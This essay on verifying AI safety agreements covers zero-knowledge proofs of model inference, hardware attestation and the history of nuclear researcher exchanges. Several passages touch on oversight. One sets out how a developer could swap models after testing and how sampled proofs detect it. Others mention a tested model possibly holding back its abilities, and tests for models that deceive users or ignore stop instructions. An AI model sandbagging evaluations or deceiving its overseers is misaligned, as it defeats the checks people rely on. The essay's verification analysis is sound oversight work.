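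Secure hardware replaces a trusted person with a trusted chip. The chip keeps data encrypted so that even the computer's owner cannot read it, and signs a statement identifying the program it ran. Two countries could agree on a safety test, run it on a secret model inside such a chip, and see only the result. Both would have to trust whoever made the chip. Anthropic has described a related system for protecting model weights and users' data, but said the work was early and that it was too soon to predict what designs would result.

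A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics instead. Suppose you are colour-blind and a friend claims that two balls that look identical to you are different colours. You hold the balls behind your back, swap them or don't, and show them again. If your friend can see a difference, she can always tell you whether you swapped them. If she is bluffing, she has to guess, and the chance that she guesses right 20 times in a row is about one in a million. You become convinced that the colours differ, but you still don't know what they are.

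Computer scientists can now do something similar for a language model. In November 2026 Anthropic and collaborators from EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare released FlashProve, a prototype that proves a particular model wrote a particular reply. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could help check whether developers are obeying limits on the pace of AI.

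Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) give an example of a rule that governments might want to check, which is that companies widely deploy powerful models only after someone has evaluated the risks. A company could cheat by submitting a safe model for testing and then serving a different one to the public. An inspector could use FlashProve to catch this without seeing either model's weights:

1. The company calculates a "commitment" from the weights of the model it submits. This is a 6.5-megabyte file that works like a seal. The company cannot change the weights later and still match the file.
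2. The inspector tests the model, and the company proves that the answers came from the sealed weights.
3. After the release, the inspector sends prompts from ordinary users' accounts, so the company cannot tell which ones are part of the check.
4. The inspector then asks for proofs of those replies. If another model wrote one of them, the company cannot produce a valid proof.

If the company had used a different model for 1 percent of its replies, a random sample of 300 would have about a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of including at least one of those replies. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives figures from tests on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with 400 billion parameters. For a request of 1,024 tokens, the proof is about 19 megabytes, and a verifier can check it in 17 seconds. For 300 requests of that size,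 the company would need about 47 minutes on one advanced chip to prove the replies, and the inspector would need about 85 minutes to check them.

Proving every reply would take far too much computing, 72 to 94 times as much as answering. Proving one reply in a thousand would add roughly 7 to 9 percent to the company's computing bill.

The proof would show only that the company was serving the model it had submitted. The inspector would still have to work out whether that model was safe, and the company might be running a stronger one in private. The software also needs more checking, because the team wrote formal proofs that its protocol is sound but does not promise that the paper, the formally checked protocol and the working code all match. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that the work has been described as "intermediate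 progress", which seems fair.

*Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes a version of a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that lets others verify the model's answers without seeing its parameters. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) offers a method that is about 15 times as fast as the best zero-knowledge system it was compared with but gives weaker guarantees. Those guarantees may be good enough for a company checking its cloud provider, but a government would have to assume that its rival had skilled people looking for a way around them.

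Proofs about training are further from practical use. Many rules for advanced AI depend on how much computation a developer used to train a model, and regulators currently have to take the developer's word for it. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang) argues that a developer could prove this amount without revealing the training method. Until someone builds a practical system, a government that wants to check a rival's training will need inspectors, chip records or a third party that both sides trust.

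## Should AI rivals exchange researchers?

A scientist who works in another country's laboratory learns things that nobody decided to share, whereas a publication guide or a cryptographic proof passes on only what someone chose to release. The British Mission, the scientists Britain sent to the American bomb programme after the Quebec Agreement, shows how much difference this makes.

### The British Mission

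The largest British group, about 35 people at Berkeley, worked on electromagnetic separation under the Australian physicist Mark Oliphant. Oliphant became the unofficial deputy of the laboratory's director, Ernest Lawrence, and took charge when Lawrence was away. The team could see everything in this part of the project, including the full-scale plant at Oak Ridge. Less than a year earlier, Bush's committee had wanted to tell the British nothing about the method because they were not working on it.

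The British had their fullest access to electromagnetic separation, which the Americans largely gave up after the war in favour of gaseous diffusion. According to Fakley, the British scientists who joined the American diffusion programme had all left it by autumn 1944.

The 19 scientists Britain sent to Los Alamos contributed substantially to the work, and six of them led joint groups. Otto Frisch's group was the first to demonstrate the critical mass of uranium-235, the amount that can sustain a chain reaction. William Penney worked out the effects of the blast and was the only Briton on the committee that drew up the list of Japanese targets, as Lee notes.

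James Tuck helped solve the hardest problem of the plutonium bomb. In the bomb, ordinary explosives surround a ball of plutonium and squeeze it until it is dense enough to explode. The pressure must be very even, but the shock wave from each detonator spreads outwards in a curve, so several together would crush the ball out of shape. Tuck had worked on anti-tank weapons that focus an explosion. He suggested explosive lenses, blocks that combine fast and slow explosives to bend the separate waves into one that closes in from all sides at once.

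General Groves called British help useful but not vital. Hans Bethe, who ran the theoretical division at Los Alamos, called it "absolutely essential" to his division's work. Lee judges that the United States would have built the bomb before Germany without the British mission, but that the mission mattered far more than its size suggests. Fakley writes that it also gave a closed community a source of respected second opinions. AI laboratories, too, have trouble finding these among their own staff.

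### What the scientists took home

The 1946 Act forced British government employees to leave. Some lost access to papers they had written days before. The last member of the mission, Ernest Titterton, stayed by special permission until April 1947.

Congress could restrict access to the papers but could not take back what the scientists knew. Penney later led the British bomb programme. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, before Britain had begun any development work, he wrote a description of the American plutonium bomb, and Tuck wrote much more detailed notes, later known as "Tuck's Bible". So Britain kept some of the knowledge on paper, written by men who had done the work.

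This experience was valuable because building a bomb took much more than physics. According to an article in The Independent on tacit knowledge, the physicist Eugene Wigner advised his colleague Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand people, many of them working on engineering problems the physicists had underestimated.

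The American restrictions had some effect. Britain's postwar programme was weak in plutonium metallurgy, one of the subjects the Americans had closed to the mission. Researchers take home what they worked on themselves, but only part of what neighbouring groups were doing.

Experience also could not replace factories. Britain decided to build a bomb in January 1947 and tested one in October 1952, almost six years later. Los Alamos had taken little more than two years, although it had far more money and other sites made its uranium and plutonium.

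### Klaus Fuchs

Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist and a Communist, fled to Britain from the Nazis in 1933. The British interned him as an enemy alien in 1940 and cleared him for Tube Alloys in 1941. MI5, the British security service, had known since 1934 of a German consulate's report that he was a Communist, but officials gave little weight to what the Nazi government said about a refugee. Britain also badly needed theoretical physicists. When Fuchs went to America with the mission in 1943, Groves relied on British assurances about him instead of ordering an American investigation.

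By then Fuchs was already a spy. The National Archives' *Klaus Fuchs, atom spy* dates his offer to the Soviets to 1942 and the end of his spying to 1949. At Los Alamos he worked on implosion, which meant squeezing the plutonium ball, and Bethe considered him one of the most valuable people in the division. He gave the Soviets a detailed account of the plutonium bomb.

American codebreakers eventually exposed Fuchs through VENONA, their project to decipher Soviet messages, as *What's the Context?* (2020) recounts. An MI5 interrogator, William Skardon, spent months gaining his confidence and confronted him in December 1949. Fuchs denied spying, then confessed a month later. MI5's *Klaus Fuchs* describes a long confession in which he still refused to discuss some of what he had done. The British arrested him in February 1950, and on 1 March a court sentenced him to 14 years in prison.

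The University of Edinburgh, where Fuchs worked before the war, credits him with saving the Soviets at least a year. Other estimates range from one to two years. The first Soviet bomb, which they tested in August 1949, was close to a copy of the one dropped on Nagasaki. But the Soviets were also short of uranium, and a design was of little use without it, which is a reason to prefer the lower estimates. Historians know less about how much Fuchs helped with the Soviet hydrogen bomb.

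Britain responded with "positive vetting", a more intrusive check on people who did atomic work. Better vetting might well have stopped Fuchs, whose politics were already on file, but it would do much less to protect an exchange between the United States and China. Fuchs was dangerous because his hosts thought he was on their side. A Chinese researcher in an American laboratory would need no secret loyalty to report what he saw, because his employer would expect a report and a 2017 Chinese law requires citizens to support the state's intelligence work. The hosts would therefore have to control what he could see.

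In his work on nuclear safety, Jeffrey Ding describes the dilemma that contacts that spread knowledge of how to keep weapons safe can also leak knowledge of how to build them. Klaus Fuchs's understanding of implosion made him valuable both as a colleague and as a spy.

### Who works together on AI now

China overtook Britain in 2017 as the largest source of foreign co-authors on American AI safety papers and has remained so, according to Bucknall and colleagues. Most American safety papers still have no foreign co-author. The figures exclude 2023 and 2024 because the data were incomplete, so they cannot show whether recent hostility has reduced collaboration.

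The figures also count authors by where their institution is, so a Chinese citizen at Stanford counts as American. Co-authors in different countries may never have met. Co-authorship is therefore a poor measure of how many researchers move between the two countries, and an even worse measure of who gets to see inside a company.

American rules make that movement difficult. Showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country, so a company may need a licence before a Chinese employee can work on it. Published research is exempt. In 2020 President Trump barred Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to organisations that support China's military build-up. In December 2024 the two governments renewed their 1979 science agreement but limited it to basic research.

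Policy can also change within months. In May 2025 U.S. Secretary of State Marco Rubio promised to "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students in critical fields. By August President Trump was saying the country would welcome 600,000 Chinese students. Such reversals would make it hard for a researcher to plan a two-year post. China has restrictions too, and early in 2025 its authorities reportedly advised leading AI researchers to avoid travelling to the United States.

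Universities add their own checks. Bucknall and colleagues report that academics may have to look into a partner's military links, check names against sanctions lists and consider whether others could misuse the research. They also warn that precautions may stop being adequate once a technology becomes sensitive, and give early nuclear research as an example.

Track II dialogues, in which experts meet without formally representing their governments, have been easier to arrange. The best known on this subject are the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which brought together senior Chinese and Western scientists in Britain in October 2023, Beijing in March 2024, Venice that September and Shanghai in July 2025. In Beijing they proposed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. In Shanghai they called for developers to give safety assurances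 before releasing powerful models.

Bucknall and colleagues cite the dialogues' statements as evidence of high-level support for cooperation. Two of them worked at the Safe AI Forum, which runs the dialogues, so the paper is not a neutral source on this point. The dialogues have mostly produced what the paper calls coordination, in which parties agree on goals and pursue them separately, rather than collaboration, in which they do the work together.

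Government AI institutes have gone further, but only among friendly countries. In April 2024 the American and British institutes agreed to test a public model together and to explore exchanging staff, and later that year they jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. China was not a member of the international network of institutes that first met in San Francisco in November 2024. In February 2025 China presented its own counterpart to these institutes, but it is an association of existing Chinese institutions, so an American visitor would have no single laboratory to join. None of the measures that Washington and Beijing announced in 2026 would place either country's researchers in the other's laboratories.

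### How much of AI safety is tacit?

Exchanging researchers is worth the risk only for knowledge that documents leave out. If a safety finding fits in a document, a government can send the document instead.

AI research should depend less on exchanging researchers than bomb-making did, because a researcher can download another team's code and run the same experiment without learning a physical skill like casting plutonium. But written accounts of AI methods also have gaps, as Kutasov and colleagues admitted about their training method.

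Testing models probably takes more tacit knowledge than the published protocols suggest. If a model fails to plan a cyberattack, it may lack the ability, the tester may have instructed it poorly, or it may have held back. An experienced tester can often guess the reason from the transcript, and a beginner would learn to do this faster by working beside one.

Nobody seems to have measured how much this matters, but China and the United States could find out at little expense. They could give a team from each country the same public model and written protocol, and have the teams work separately. If the results matched, the written protocol would be enough. If they did not, the teams would have a good reason to meet and a specific disagreement to discuss.

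Much of the tacit knowledge in safety research is also useful for improving capabilities. Someone who can tell why a model does poorly on a safety test can probably tell why it does poorly on anything else. The safety findings that are hardest to share without exchanging researchers are therefore often the ones where an exchange could also help a rival improve its capabilities.

### Four designs

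The designs below run from the least exposed to the most.

| Design | What a visitor can learn | Nearest nuclear precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Track II meeting | What the other side chooses to say | Scientific delegations between the United States and China in the 1970s |
| Joint test of a public model | How the other side tests models | The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 |
| Work in a third country | How the other side's researchers approach a problem | The Montreal laboratory during the war |
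| Secondment to a frontier laboratory | Unreleased models, training methods and plans | The British at Los Alamos |

Between 1972 and 1977, before the United States and China had full diplomatic relations, about five scientific delegations a year travelled in each direction. Hecker describes a July 1978 visit to Los Alamos by 12 Chinese scientists, whose hosts could show them research facilities outside the secret areas.

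The security objection to such meetings is that a host may not know who the guests are. At a banquet in Washington in January 1979, Harold Agnew, then director of Los Alamos, told the Chinese physicist K. C. Wang that his interest was "defense science". Agnew did not know that Wang had led the experimental work on China's bomb. An AI researcher could just as easily reveal too much over dinner to someone whose work they knew nothing about.

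But nobody has shown that the conversation harmed the United States, and it led to the invitation that took Agnew to the Chinese test site. He brought home rock samples for Los Alamos to analyse. According to AFSA, the professional association of American diplomats, what American visitors learned about the site's geology and the depth of its tunnels later helped the United States estimate the power of Chinese weapons more precisely. A government can also brief its experts before a meeting on what to avoid. The more serious complaint about Track II dialogues is that participants learn too little because they usually cannot discuss unreleased work. They also usually cannot commit anyone to act on what they agree.

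A joint test would produce more. Both teams could download the same open model, run it on their own computers and then meet to compare results. Neither would gain access to a model it did not already have. As with detailed test protocols, the American testers might reveal their best ways of drawing out hidden abilities. They could reduce this risk by testing whether a model deceives its users or ignores an instruction to stop, rather than testing its weapons or hacking abilities. Each side could also decide beforehand which methods to bring. OpenAI and Anthropic ran a similar test as commercial rivals, with more access than this design would need.

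Working in a third country would let researchers spend months together without entering either side's laboratories. Singapore is an obvious candidate, since it has already hosted talks on safety research among scientists from both countries. Friendships made this way can last. The American physicist Ray Nix and Yang Fujia, who later connected Los Alamos with the Chinese weapons programme, met in 1964 as young researchers in the same group in Copenhagen. Neither government could have planned this connection, and its benefit took about fifteen years to appear.

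But a neutral location does not keep secrets safe. Alan Nunn May, the physicist whose spying helped toughen the McMahon Act, had worked at the Montreal laboratory. Researchers take their employers' secrets with them, and a shared laboratory would attract recruiters from several intelligence services. The two countries could address this by sending academics who have never had access to a company's unreleased models. They would also have to limit the laboratory's computing power, or American officials would reasonably worry that it was a way around the chip controls. With those limits, the laboratory could study small open models, test methods and ways to verify agreements, but its researchers would learn little about the newest systems.

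Seconding researchers to a frontier laboratory would solve that problem but create a much bigger one. A visitor who worked on the safety of an unreleased model would learn what it could do, and probably a good deal about how the company had made it. Los Alamos kept British scientists out of plutonium chemistry, which worked tolerably because they could still be useful on implosion. Closing off sensitive groups is also the usual proposal for AI companies, but a safety researcher who cannot see the new model or how it was trained can do little useful work there.

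A better reply is that a resident visitor might notice if the rival began something alarming, and that each country would accept the exposure in return for equal access to the other. But an inspector with a narrow list of questions could give much of the same reassurance while learning less. The United States and China should therefore put off secondment for now and start with joint tests, which offer more technical benefit than Track II meetings for only a little more exposure.

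The case for secondment is stronger between allies, whose governments have less to fear from each other's progress. They still have to worry about who else might get the knowledge. An American laboratory that took in British researchers would be wise to have the American government vet them as well as the British, which Groves did not do with Fuchs.
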